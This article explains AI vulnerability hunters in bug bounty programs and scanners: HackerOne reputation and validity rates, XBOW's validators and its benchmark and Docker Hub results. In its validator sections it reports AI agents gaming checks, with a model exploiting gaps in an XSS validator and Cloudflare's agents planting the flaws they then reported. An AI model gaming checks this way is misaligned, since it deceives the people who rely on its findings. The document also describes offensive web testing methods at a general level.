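# AI web vulnerability hunters in bug bounty programs and commercial scanners

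## How bug bounties and web scanners work, and what counts as a valid report

AI web vulnerability hunters are software that uses large language models to look for security flaws in running websites. Outsiders use some of them to find flaws to report to bug bounty programs, which are standing offers by organisations to pay for valid reports. Others are built into commercial web scanners, which companies buy to test their own sites. Both uses have grown since 2024. The bounty hunters drew wide attention in June 2025, when a system called XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for other organisations. HackerOne calls such a system a "hackbot".

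How well a ranking like that measures a machine's ability to attack depends on how programs judge reports and how the platform turns those judgments into points. The competing platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti all publish each program's rules and scope (the sites and kinds of flaw it accepts), take in reports and, for customers who want it, check them. However, they do not all define "valid" the same way.

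### Paid programs and disclosure programs

Many organisations invite reports without paying for them, through a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP). HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* explains that a VDP tells finders where to send a report, what they may test and that they will not face legal action for it. A paid program adds a table of rewards.

HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* notes that vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs) attract less attention than bug bounty programs because they pay no bounties, and that they often cover more of an organisation's systems. An automated hunter therefore has more systems to test in VDPs and fewer rivals who have already tested them. Other things being equal, a hundred accepted reports to VDPs are weaker evidence of skill than a hundred to well-paid programs, where experienced people have had a reason to look first.

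### The path of a report

Suppose a hackbot finds that an online shop runs a script hidden in a customer's display name, and the bot's operator reports this through HackerOne. The report starts with the status *new*, which shows only that someone submitted it.

If the shop pays for HackerOne's triage service, an AI agent reads the report first, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, the agent can pass the report to the validation team, queue it for a human intake analyst or, when confident enough, close it or ask for more information on its own. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, says agents now process close to half of reports this way. If the agent closes a report, the researcher can send it back to a person by commenting on it.

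An analyst then tries to reproduce the flaw. If the report's instructions aren't sufficient, the report moves to *needs more info* and closes as informative after 30 days. If the analyst reproduces the flaw, the shop's own staff take over. Some companies repeat the check. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a handbook page for the software company's security team, tells staff to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation. According to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, the first validation typically takes two to four business days, and the program's review takes another four to ten days.

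A report that passes becomes *triaged*. In HackerOne's *Report States*, this means that the flaw is live and reproducible. The status is good evidence that the flaw exists, though in rare cases a triaged report still ends up as a duplicate or as informative. Bugcrowd uses the word less consistently. *Understanding substates*, written for researchers, applies it to a submission that may be valid and needs another look, while *Assigning Submission Statuses*, written for program owners, applies it to one that an engineer has confirmed as valid and unique.

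*Resolved*, the best outcome for a report, means the organisation accepted the flaw as real and dealt with it. The label doesn't indicate severity or difficulty, so a trivial leak and a full server takeover both receive it.

A *duplicate* is harder to interpret. Usually someone else has already reported the same real flaw, so the program learns nothing new, but the hunter has still shown that it can find such a flaw (unless it copied a public report). HackerOne also lets programs use the label when one fix resolves several reports. And a report can duplicate an invalid one, so a count of duplicates doesn't show how many describe real flaws.

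An *informative* report contains correct information that the program will not act on. The flaw may be out of scope, or the organisation may know about it and have accepted the risk. *Not applicable* is for reports with no reproducible issue and no demonstrated security consequence, and *spam* is for reports that describe no legitimate flaw at all. Not applicable is the closest category to a false positive, a claimed flaw that is not real, but they are not the same. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings* lists behaviours that programs normally close as invalid, including missing cookie protections, visible software version numbers and scripts that a user can run only against their own account. A scanner may describe all of these correctly, but they offer no realistic way to do harm.

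### What a leaderboard ranks

HackerOne converts these outcomes into reputation points. A hacker starts with 100, according to HackerOne's *Reputation*. A triaged report adds 7, which HackerOne takes back if the report later closes as anything but resolved. An informative report changes nothing, a not-applicable one subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. A duplicate of a resolved report can add 2, or subtract 5 if the original was already public.

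A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the program's average payment. Bounties at least one standard deviation above that average earn 50 points. A $500 bounty from a program that usually pays little can therefore earn more points than a $5,000 bounty from one that usually pays a lot.

A hunter can climb by finding a few important flaws or many small ones, since eight accepted reports without a bounty bring 56 points and one accepted report with a top-tier bounty brings 57. The penalty for errors is fairly small. Five accepted reports bring 35 points, enough to offset seven not-applicable ones, so a hunter whose reports all end in one of those two ways gains points as long as more than about 42% are accepted. Informative reports don't change the score.

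HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* concedes that reputation sometimes obscured the quality of a hacker's reports by rewarding quantity, and introduces two averages to correct for this. Signal is the average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50. In an example from HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, two hackers both have 141 points, but one has a Signal of 4.6 and the other 2.09.

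Signal has a blind spot of its own, since it ignores duplicates and informative reports. For a hacker with r resolved and n not-applicable reports,

Signal = (7r − 5n) / (r + n).

This equals 1 when r = n. Node.js, a widely used open-source project, adopted that threshold to filter out poor reports, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). A hacker can meet it with one baseless report for every real one, plus any number of duplicates.

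HackerOne's main leaderboard ranks hackers by reputation, without using their Signal or Impact averages. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* describes separate views for paid programs, VDPs and both together, for individuals and for teams ("collectives"), and for a chosen period. Country boards include only hackers who have selected a country in their profile, so first place on one means the most points in that view and period among those who opted in. Because reputation is a total that grows with the number of reports, the ranking favours anyone who can test many sites at once. HackerOne's *90 Day Leaderboard*, from an older set of documentation, describes a board that multiplied reputation by the hacker's percentile ranks for Signal and Impact, so large numbers of poor reports counted for less.

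### How a web scanner works

Companies were scanning websites automatically long before language models. The standard method, dynamic application security testing (DAST), examines a running application from outside, without its source code. The scanner first crawls the site to map it. Burp Scanner, part of the widely used Burp Suite, does this by following links, submitting forms and logging in where necessary, according to its maker, PortSwigger. The scanner then audits what it has found. PortSwigger's *Auditing* distinguishes passive checks, which only observe normal traffic, from active checks, which send altered requests. Burp Scanner also analyses the site's JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser.

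In an active check of a search box, the scanner might search for a random word and look for it in the page that comes back. If the word is there, the scanner searches again with characters that have a special meaning in web pages. A safe site converts these into plain text. If they return unconverted, the scanner records a probable flaw. Other checks look for a database error message or an unusual delay. Each check follows a fixed rule about which response to a test input suggests a flaw.

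The rules fail when a flaw produces no telltale response. PortSwigger's *Dynamic application security testing (DAST)* lists the main gaps: "blind" flaws that have no visible effect, inputs that the site does not expose, and flaws that need an unusual combination of inputs. A good way to find blind flaws is for the scanner to put a web address it controls in the input and check whether the site's server contacts it. Closing the other two gaps requires some understanding of the application.

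A language model can help at several points in a scan. During the crawl, it can fill in forms with plausible values, which gets the scanner through registration or checkout steps that would reject random text. During the audit, it can choose tests to suit the page, rewrite a test that a filter has blocked, or assess whether an ambiguous response indicates a flaw. It can also run the whole process as an agent, deciding each step and using the conventional scanner as one of its tools. Mistakes during the crawl cause the scanner to miss part of the site, but if the model makes the final decision on findings, it can report a flaw that doesn't exist or dismiss a real one.

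### The flaws, and which of them software can confirm

The table describes the main kinds of web flaw, each with a demonstration that does no damage.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Harmless demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting (XSS) | The site copies part of a link into its page without making it safe, so script in the link runs in the browser of whoever opens it. | A search link makes the results page open a box with the number 1. |
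| Stored XSS | The site saves the script and serves it to later visitors. | A display name opens the same box for anyone who views the profile. |
| SQL injection | The application pastes a user's input into a database command, and the input changes the command. | A search term tells the database to wait five seconds, and the page arrives five seconds late. |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | An outsider makes the site's server send requests to addresses of the outsider's choice, including internal ones. | A tester gives an image-import form the address of their own server and sees the site's server connect. |
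| XML external entities (XXE) | The software that reads XML, a format for structured data, follows a reference in a document to an outside file or address. | An uploaded document refers to a text file on the tester's server, and the site fetches it. |
| Path traversal | A manipulated file name leads the application out of the folder it should serve. | A download link returns a test file from the folder above. |
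| Remote code execution (RCE) | An outsider's code runs on the server. | The server works out a sum and returns the answer. |
| Cache poisoning | A cache, which keeps copies of pages for many visitors, stores a copy that an outsider has altered. | On an unused test address, a word from one visitor's request appears on a second visitor's page. |
| Open redirect | A link to a trusted site forwards visitors to any address written into the link. | A shop's login link leads to example.com. |
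| Broken access control | A user can read or do what only others should. In the commonest form, insecure direct object reference (IDOR), changing an identifier is enough. | A tester changes an invoice number and sees an invoice from their own second account. |
| Business logic flaw | The code runs as written but permits something that the organisation never intended. | A shop accepts a single-use voucher twice. |

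For the first eight flaws, from XSS to cache poisoning, software can usually confirm the finding without knowing what the application is for. The proof is an event that should not happen on almost any site, such as a script running, a server making a request or a file being returned. Similarly, in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, co-founder Michiel Prins names XSS, RCE, XXE and SSRF as "deterministic" flaws on which hackbots do consistently well. HackerOne's own tool for automatically exploiting reported flaws has similar limits. HackerOne's *When Security Teams Can Prove Exposure Risk, They Can Reduce It Faster* lists the types it covers as exposed credentials and other sensitive information, XSS and other injection flaws.

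Software can confirm that something happened, but whether it matters may still depend on the application. A website for learning to program runs its users' code on purpose, and many services fetch any address that a customer supplies. An open redirect is easy to confirm, but HackerOne lists it as ineligible unless the reporter shows some further harm.

With broken access control, the main question is whether the data were meant to be private. Software can log in with two test accounts and show that one can read the other's data, but this test alone doesn't establish that the data were private, since a public profile would give the same result. Business logic flaws are harder still. If a site accepts a voucher twice, nothing in the second response marks it as wrong, so the tester has to know or infer that the voucher was meant to work once.

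### The validity rate

The usual figure for comparing hunters is the validity rate, the share of reports that programs accept as real:

validity rate = accepted reports / all reports counted.

On HackerOne, accepted reports are those currently triaged or resolved. Suppose that of ten reports, three are resolved, one is triaged, two are duplicates of valid reports, one is informative, one is not applicable and two are new. Four are accepted, but it is harder to decide whether to count any of the other six.

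| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of all ten | 4/10 | 40% |
| Accepted, leaving out the two pending reports | 4/8 | 50% |
| Accepted, leaving out pending reports and duplicates | 4/6 | 67% |
| Accepted plus duplicates, leaving out pending reports | 6/8 | 75% |
| Accepted plus duplicates plus pending, out of all ten | 8/10 | 80% |

Leaving out reports that are still awaiting a decision is reasonable, but counting them as valid assumes they will be accepted. Duplicates of valid reports should count if the purpose is to learn whether a system can find real flaws, but not if a program owner wants to know how much useful work arrives.

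The platforms differ in what they count as valid. An older version of HackerOne's *Submissions Dashboard* divides the number of triaged and resolved reports by the total submitted, which gives 40% here. Intigriti's *Leaderboard, reputation and streak*, by Lise, also counts duplicates of valid reports, accepted risks and informative reports as valid, which gives 70%. But Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* treats informative reports as neutral. Bugcrowd counts its equivalent, "informational", as valid.

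Published figures often omit the method. HackerOne's *Hai Triage*, a sales page, puts invalid submissions at 60–80% without specifying whether that includes duplicates. Low validity rates are not new. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, last edited in 2015, gave the average share of valid reports as 19% across its programs and 4.6% for Facebook's, so a hackbot with 40% valid reports would have been well above average.

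No version of the rate counts findings that the operator held back. Suppose the system behind the ten reports had produced a hundred raw findings, and a person had discarded ninety before submitting the rest. The program would still have accepted four of ten reports, but only four of the system's hundred findings would have been confirmed as valid.

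## How automated checks separate real bugs from invented ones

Language models write plausible vulnerability reports much faster than people can check them, and many of the reports describe flaws that don't exist. In *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, the code-scanning company Semgrep had Anthropic's Claude look for IDOR flaws in source code, and 78% of the findings were false positives. The networking company Cisco also found that frontier models' claims are wrong "at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless", according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

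XBOW could report flaws in bulk because separate software tested its agents' claims first. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explained how these checks work in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Dolan-Gavitt is a professor at New York University and builds AI agents for offensive security ("offsec") at XBOW.

### The base-rate problem

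An agent that can run commands and test its own ideas still reports flaws that don't exist. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's.

The more general difficulty is that flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of people who have a disease and for 99% of people who don't, when only 1 person in 10,000 has it. The same numbers work for a test that looks for a flaw present in 1 of every 10,000 places on websites. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the flaw is real when the test raises an alarm:

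P(flaw | alarm) = P(alarm | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(alarm)

P(alarm) = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.010098

P(flaw | alarm) = 0.99 × 0.0001 / 0.010098 ≈ 0.0098

Suppose 100 out of a million places have the flaw, and the test detects 99 of them. If it also raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 999,900 places, that adds 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 total alarms, 99 are correct, or just under 1%.

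Detecting more of the flaws barely helps, since even a test that never missed one would be right in only 100 of 10,099 alarms. Reducing false alarms from one per 100 sound places to one per 10,000 helps much more, because about half of all alarms would then be right. The result also depends on how rare flaws are, and Dolan-Gavitt chose 1 in 10,000 only as an illustration. If 1 place in 100 had the flaw, half of the original test's alarms would be right.

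Odds make checks easier to compare. In this example, the alarm goes off for 99% of real flaws and 1% of places without a flaw, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a real flaw by 99. That raises them from 1:9,999 to about 1:101, so an alarm is still far more likely to be false than real.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If an agent attacks a site with no vulnerabilities 100 times, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reliable check filters out these false alarms. The abstract of XBOW's talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) presents the main benefit as letting an agent make any number of attempts without adding to the work of human reviewers.

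### Evidence that ordinary code can check

To filter out invented bugs, XBOW split the work between a language model and a validator written in ordinary code. The model searches for flaws and, when it has a candidate, supplies evidence in a form that XBOW has specified. The validator then tests that evidence, and the model's confidence in the finding has no effect on the result.

This keeps the model's flexibility where it is useful. For example, an agent can work out that a site requires input in an unusual encoding and prepare the evidence to match. The validator doesn't need to handle the encoding, because it only checks for the result.

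Dolan-Gavitt sorted validators by whether they run without manual work and whether they need the target's cooperation, meaning that someone with access to the system prepares it for the test. Testers can install their own copy of open-source software and prepare it themselves.

| Validator | Needs the target's cooperation? | Fully automatic? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSS, open redirect and cache-poisoning checks | No | Yes | Bug bounties |
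| Heuristic checks for file reading, remote code execution, SQL injection and SSRF | No | Yes | Bug bounties, with somewhat more false positives |
| Canary in a server file, a database or an internal web server | Yes | Yes | Large scans of open-source software |
| Canary in another user's data or an administrators' area | Yes for administrators' areas; a second test account may be enough for user data | No | Targeted searches |

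A bounty hunter normally can't plant anything on a company's servers, so the first two rows matter most for bug bounties.

### The checks step by step

For XSS, the agent submits a web address and, if the flaw appears only after login, the browser state needed to reproduce it. The validator opens the address in a headless browser, a real browser that runs without a window. It then checks that a dialog box with the agreed message appears and that it comes from the expected site, because a script running on another site would not show that the target is vulnerable. XBOW also accepted a message in the browser's console, a log for developers, because web firewalls sometimes block attempts to open a dialog.

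For open redirects, the validator similarly confirms that the first address belongs to the target and that the browser ends up on a domain XBOW controls.

For SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests, one telling the database to wait one second and the other five. The validator sends both itself and checks whether the response times differ by about four seconds. This comparison is more reliable than one slow response because a server that is slow for some other reason should delay both requests by about the same amount. A change in server load between the requests could still produce a wrong result. The method is also fairly safe because XBOW can prove the flaw without downloading or changing any data, as Ciccone (2026) notes in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*

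Cache poisoning needs a longer procedure. A cache decides whether two requests are the same by comparing certain parts of them, and it ignores the rest. If an ignored ("unkeyed") part can change the page, one visitor's request can determine what other visitors receive. XBOW's validator tests for a version that replaces a working page with an error. The agent supplies a normal request, the ignored field and a value for that field. The validator then takes three steps:

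1. It sends the normal request ten times to establish a baseline, and discards responses that vary.
2. It adds the agent's value to the request and checks that the site returns an error.
3. It stores that error in the cache and requests the page again without the added value. If the error still comes back, the cache has served the altered copy to a normal request.

Each test uses a random marker that gives it a separate cache entry. Without the marker, the validator could block the page for real visitors.

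A planted canary is a long random string that the tester puts where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly reached that place, because the string is practically impossible to guess. A canary in a file outside the website's public folder can reveal file-reading flaws and remote code execution, one in a database record can reveal SQL injection, and one in a page on an internal server can reveal SSRF. XBOW used canaries when scanning thousands of applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software.

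XBOW's commercial product has the same feature. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the testing system receives only the canary's location and a hash, which can confirm a correct answer without revealing it. Customers also have to confirm that the location is private, because an agent could otherwise read the canary from a public field without exploiting anything.

### How the model fooled the XSS check

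A model may find a way to satisfy a validator without finding a flaw. Canaries resist this fairly well because they rely on a secret planted in the target, but checks that work without the target's cooperation have no such secret. Dolan-Gavitt described a model exploiting three errors in its XSS validator.

The first was a failure to check the type of address. Some addresses that browsers accept consist of script instead of pointing to a page, and the agent found that one of these could pass as proof of XSS even though its script ran without involving the target site.

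The second error was that XBOW had switched off the browser's same-origin policy, which stops one site's pages from interfering with another's. Dolan-Gavitt explained that without this protection, the model "realized it could rewrite history".

The third came from the allowance for web firewalls, which let the validator accept a console message as evidence of XSS. The model exploited this weaker standard.

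In all three cases the validator followed its instructions, but the instructions didn't describe an XSS flaw precisely enough. A deterministic check gives the same answer for the same evidence, even when that answer is wrong. Better models can also expose new gaps in a validator. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 occasionally produced XSS cases that XBOW's validator wrongly accepted.

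The internet company Cloudflare used agents to search its own source code for vulnerabilities. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edited the code so that their exploit would work and then reported the flaw they had created. Cloudflare now runs each exploit against an untouched copy of the code.

Reviewing a few validators is easier than reviewing thousands of findings. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that generates and tests proofs that a flaw is exploitable. Its validators need careful review once for each kind of attacker capability, such as running code or reading a file. Correcting a validator improves all its later decisions, but one uncorrected error can let through any number of false findings.

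### The trade-off between false positives and missed flaws

Even a correct validator needs a standard of proof. Dolan-Gavitt's example was arbitrary file read, a flaw that lets an outsider read files on a server. A lenient check requires one request that returns the server's list of user accounts, a file with a standard name and format. This produces more false positives, since a tutorial that displays a sample of the file might pass. A strict check requires the agent to supply a short program that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. The strict check is much harder to pass by accident, but it misses more real flaws, such as one that exposes only certain files.

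XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, put the system's false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. He said that every bug reported to HackerOne had been validated, and XBOW's staff also reviewed reports before submission. The article doesn't break the rate down by type or specify whether it applies before or after that human review, so the rate can't be compared directly with the share of reports that programs rejected.

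Some results were outside that range. In file-read tests that de Moor and Ziegler reported in August 2025, the agent's false-positive rate was 18% with its earlier models and zero with GPT-5, which produced almost twice as many findings. They don't give the number of findings, so it is hard to tell how reliable the zero is. But the improvement fits the base-rate calculation. If a better model proposes a larger share of real flaws, a smaller share of the findings that pass the same check will be false.

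XBOW's descriptions of its false positives also vary. The Black Hat talk has "zero false positives" in its title, while the description of XBOW's webinar *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives* refers to "near-zero" false positives.

### Access control, business logic and intended behaviour

Access control bugs produce no telltale event for a validator to look for. In *Getting to "Should I?", Instead of "Can I?"*, XBOW security researcher Muñoz (2026) describes spending about an hour deciding whether one suspected IDOR was real, because the application had no clear documentation of who should see what.

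Source code doesn't always show whether a bug is real, either. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in a business-intelligence platform that let users delete other people's access tokens, the credentials that programs use to connect to it. The platform checked whether the user had permission before deleting a token, but it built the description of the token from that user's own details, so the check always passed. A language model read the code and reported no flaw. When the researchers asked whether anything restricted the deletion, the model pointed to that check.

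Canaries can help here if a person decides where to put them, such as in another user's private profile or an area for administrators. Dolan-Gavitt used this method to find an authorization bypass in Redmine, a project management system. But the person who plants the canary has already decided what should be private, which is the difficult part, so the agent only has to find a way in.

As a rule of thumb, Dolan-Gavitt considers canaries, or secret strings, suited to breaches of confidentiality. Reading one proves that data leaked, but not that an outsider could change or delete anything. In a controlled test of code repairs, *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) uses a unique marker to detect unauthorised reading and inspects the database to detect unauthorised changes. A bounty hunter can rarely inspect a live site's database. Canaries may also miss flaws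 such as a voucher that works twice, which breaks a shop's rules but doesn't necessarily reveal a secret.

Some findings pass a validator even though the application is behaving as its owner intends. Dolan-Gavitt gave the example of software for home storage devices, which often lets users read any file on the device by design. An agent can retrieve a planted file from such a system without finding a vulnerability. A bug bounty program may also reject a real flaw because its policy excludes that type. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says many of the company's reports were marked "informative" because programs didn't want flaws in third-party software or certain classes of flaw, such as cache poisoning.

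These limits affect which flaws a bounty system reports. In CyberScoop's article, Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis says the flaws found by XBOW and similar agents vary widely in impact but are relatively easy to test for and confirm with software. A system can therefore produce a long list of validated findings yet have little ability to find flaws for which no validator exists.

### Models that check models

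Dolan-Gavitt didn't rule out letting models judge their own work in the future. He pointed to Google's and OpenAI's gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which he attributed to models verifying their own answers. *The Road to Top 1* explains that XBOW was already using language models for some of its validation when it topped the US leaderboard in June 2025.

By November 2026, XBOW had come to use AI agents to confirm most classes of flaw. Its *Vulnerability classification* lists 63 classes. Ordinary code confirms 15 of them, including XSS, SQL injection and SSRF. AI agents confirm 39, including IDOR and business logic errors, and XBOW warns that "some false positives are possible" for this group. The other nine are informational, so XBOW doesn't try to exploit them.

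XBOW claims on its product page that code confirms all findings in generally available classes, but its own classification assigns 35 of those classes to AI agents. Ciccone wrote in June 2026 that most of XBOW's checks were deterministic. That could still be true when counting findings rather than classes, since a few common classes such as XSS may account for most findings.

For IDORs, XBOW first had a model list arguments for and against each finding and then decide. Muñoz says this worked better than expected, but the model didn't know how the application was supposed to behave. XBOW then added agents that log in under different roles, such as manager or ordinary user, and record what each role can normally do. The validator compares a suspected flaw with these records. Muñoz says false positives then "drop significantly" but gives no figure. The validator could still miss a real flaw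 if the application already gives a role too much access, because the records could make that access look normal.

Ziegler found in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos Preview rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but it sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, combines code and models in its Security Agent, which it described in 2026. The agent's model validators try to exploit each finding again and must meet security experts' written criteria for proving a real attack. AWS reports an attack success rate of 92.5% on CVE Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws, when the agent received explicit instructions and could ask a grader whether an exploit had worked. Without the instructions or the grader, the rate was 80%. The difference suggests that reliable feedback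 helps, though the instructions changed at the same time. Neither rate measures how often the validators accept false findings.

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, measured the effect more directly by running a Claude-based agent 20 times against Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop for security training. In half the runs, a second model reviewed the findings before the agent reported them. The median share of reported findings that were real was 47.1% with this review and 35.3% without it.

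A follow-up with 40 runs on two training applications tested the model's review and a set of fixed rules, separately and together. The rules alone caught no false positives, the model alone caught 17.5%, and the two together caught 22.6% while keeping 93.8% of the real findings. A real finding was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a false one (93.8% against 77.4%), compared with 99 times in Dolan-Gavitt's example. These figures are provisional, because models from the same family judged which findings were real and a planned human check was still pending. They also aren't evidence against validators like XBOW's, because the fixed rules handled severity and acceptance and didn't replay exploits.

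Cloudflare has results on a larger scale, though from source code rather than live websites. One agent searches for flaws, a separate agent tries to disprove each finding, and a second system using a different model judges the findings that remain. Of 20,799 raw candidates, about 12,057 (58%) survived the first validation. The other 42% includes duplicates and plausible findings that still needed manual reproduction, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Surviving validation also doesn't establish that a finding was real.

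FLINT, a tool by Yang and colleagues, looks for access-control flaws in source code. Its model lists the data that each part of an application touches and the permission checks that seem to protect it. A conventional program then traces where the values in each check come from, and treats the data as protected only if it can verify the check. In the token example, the model classified the code as safe, but the program rejected that result because no value in the permission check came from the stored token.

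The researchers tested FLINT on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. It flagged an average of 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while its underlying model alone flagged 46.7%. But FLINT needs the application's source code, so bounty hunters can use it only on targets whose code they can obtain.

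## Controlled tests of AI web hackers

A bug bounty record contains only the reports an operator chose to send, so it omits the flaws the system missed and the number of attempts each success took. Tests on chosen targets can measure both, at least when the testers know where the flaws are, and can give people and machines the same task. XBOW ran the best-known test of this kind in 2024, a year before it topped the US leaderboard.

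### XBOW's 104 challenges

In July 2024, XBOW (2024) announced that its system had solved, without human help, 75% of 543 web security exercises from training providers such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, de Moor recalled first thinking that something must be wrong. The exercises are so well known that their answers were probably in the model's training data.

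XBOW then hired several penetration-testing firms, which attack customers' systems on request and report the weaknesses, to write new exercises. *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) reports that XBOW gave the firms a list of vulnerability classes to cover, including SQL injection, IDOR and SSRF, and left the design to them. They produced 104 challenges, each hiding a canary, here called a "flag", for the solver to find. The system solved 85% of the challenges. That makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, though the new set may have been easier than the old one.

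To compare its 85% score with human performance, XBOW gave the same challenges to five professional penetration testers: one principal, one staff, two senior and one junior. The principal tester, Federico Muttis, who has more than 20 years of experience, also scored 85%. The staff tester scored 59%. Together, the five testers solved 91 challenges (87.5%), while XBOW solved 88. XBOW outscored each tester on the easy and medium challenges and came second to Muttis on the hard ones.

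The people had 40 hours and XBOW's system took 28 minutes, but these figures measure different things. Forty hours was the time limit, so it doesn't show how quickly Muttis reached 85%. The system would have had only 16 seconds per challenge if it had worked on them one at a time, so it almost certainly attacked many at once. If so, the 28 minutes depends on how many copies XBOW ran as well as how fast each one worked. Customers get results sooner either way, but total computing time would be a better measure of effort.

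### What the comparison leaves out

Everyone who attempts a capture-the-flag challenge knows that it contains a flaw and that finding the flag proves success. A tester on a real site has no flag to confirm a finding and may spend days on pages with no flaws. The scoring also doesn't penalize false claims. A system that reported ten nonexistent flaws before finding the flag would score as well as one that reported none, but the staff of a bug bounty program would have to read all eleven reports. The challenges also leave out duplicate reports, scope rules and programs that don't accept certain classes of flaw.

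The human sample is small and includes only one principal tester, so the claim that the system matched a top professional depends on one person's score. XBOW also both commissioned the test and reported the results. XBOW argues that most real-world flaws resemble its easy and medium challenges, where its system did best. If so, the test is better evidence about routine flaws than about the difficult ones for which companies hire people like Muttis. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, later called the challenges "artificial exercises" and gave this as a reason for moving on to real software.

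XBOW published the set in November 2024, included a marker string, and asked model developers to keep the set out of their training data. Toolmakers have since used it to advertise their own agents, and those scores are harder to interpret. Shannon's *Benchmark results* reports 100 of 104 for an agent that could read the source code, on a version from which Shannon's makers had removed hints, and warns against comparing this directly with the 85%. Shannon's documentation also reports an average of 42 minutes per challenge, which makes it still less plausible that XBOW's agent attempted the challenges one at a time. Another toolmaker's report, pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026), found that 39 of the 104 challenges no longer build as published, so recent scores depend on how each company repaired them. Any model trained since late 2024 may also have had solutions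 in its training data.

### The Docker Hub scan

XBOW's next test used real software in which nobody had planted a flaw. Its source was Docker Hub, the library of packaged applications where XBOW could install its own copies and place canaries in them. Dolan-Gavitt described the procedure at Black Hat in August 2025:

1. XBOW collected data on about 25 million repositories, including how often people had downloaded each one, its size and its last update.
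2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the contents looked like a web application, whether the project was mature and whether the planned attacks made sense for it. XBOW ranked the candidates by how likely they were to be realistic web applications.
3. XBOW changed default passwords, closed unnecessary network ports and planted canaries in the applications it had selected.
4. Agents attacked each application 100 times for each of several goals: reading a file or running code, XSS, SSRF and, where there was a database, SQL injection.

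The third step prevented easy but meaningless successes. When default passwords were left unchanged, agents collected many canaries by logging in as the administrator. They were also good at attacking internal services that a sensibly configured installation would never expose.

Each application therefore went through 300 attacks, or 400 if it had a database. According to the abstract of Dolan-Gavitt's talk, the scan covered thousands of applications, so it must have taken more than half a million attempts. At the 1% false-alarm rate in his medical example, those attempts would have produced over 5,000 false alarms.

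XBOW also gave the agents the contents of each package, so they could read the application's files. Dolan-Gavitt said that agents find more flaws this way. A bounty hunter testing a company's live site usually has no source code, can't plant a canary and would annoy the owner by attacking the same page hundreds of times. The scan is good evidence that the agents can find unknown flaws, but they had more help than they would have in a bounty program.

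By August 2025 XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities. Twenty-two had received CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, and most of the others were waiting for one. Around 650 more issues were in a backlog. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them reports. One agent found a way to read any file on a server through the demonstration version of MapProxy, a program for serving maps. The same version was running on real public servers, but the maintainers hadn't replied after 90 days.

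Dolan-Gavitt broke the reported flaws down by class. The numbers below follow from his percentages.

| Class | Share of reports | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected XSS | 46.0% | 80 |
| Path traversal | 10.3% | 18 |
| Open redirect | 9.2% | 16 |
| SSRF | 8.0% | 14 |
| XXE | 6.9% | 12 |
| RCE | 6.3% | 11 |
| Stored XSS | 5.7% | 10 |
| Other file reading | 3.4% | 6 |
| Template injection (code hidden in a page template) | 1.1% | 2 |
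| SQL injection | 0.6% | 1 |

XBOW's choice of validators explains much of this list. Nearly every class is either a goal XBOW set or a way of reaching one, as when an XXE flaw lets an agent read a file. The automatic scan had no check for IDOR or business logic flaws, so their absence from the list doesn't indicate how common they were. GitHub's AI framework for auditing open-source code, which leaves final verification to GitHub's security researchers, produced a very different mix of results. Many of its findings let one user log in as another or read another user's private data.

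A validator defines the result an agent must achieve, but the agent may exploit other kinds of flaw to achieve it. XBOW gave an agent a compiled copy of Scoold, a question-and-answer platform, and told it to find a way to read files on the server. According to Scoold's maintainer, the agent examined the compiled code, found a way around the login check and combined it with a feature of a configuration library to read the files. Dolan-Gavitt listed the result as an authentication bypass, a type of flaw for which the automatic scan had no dedicated validator.

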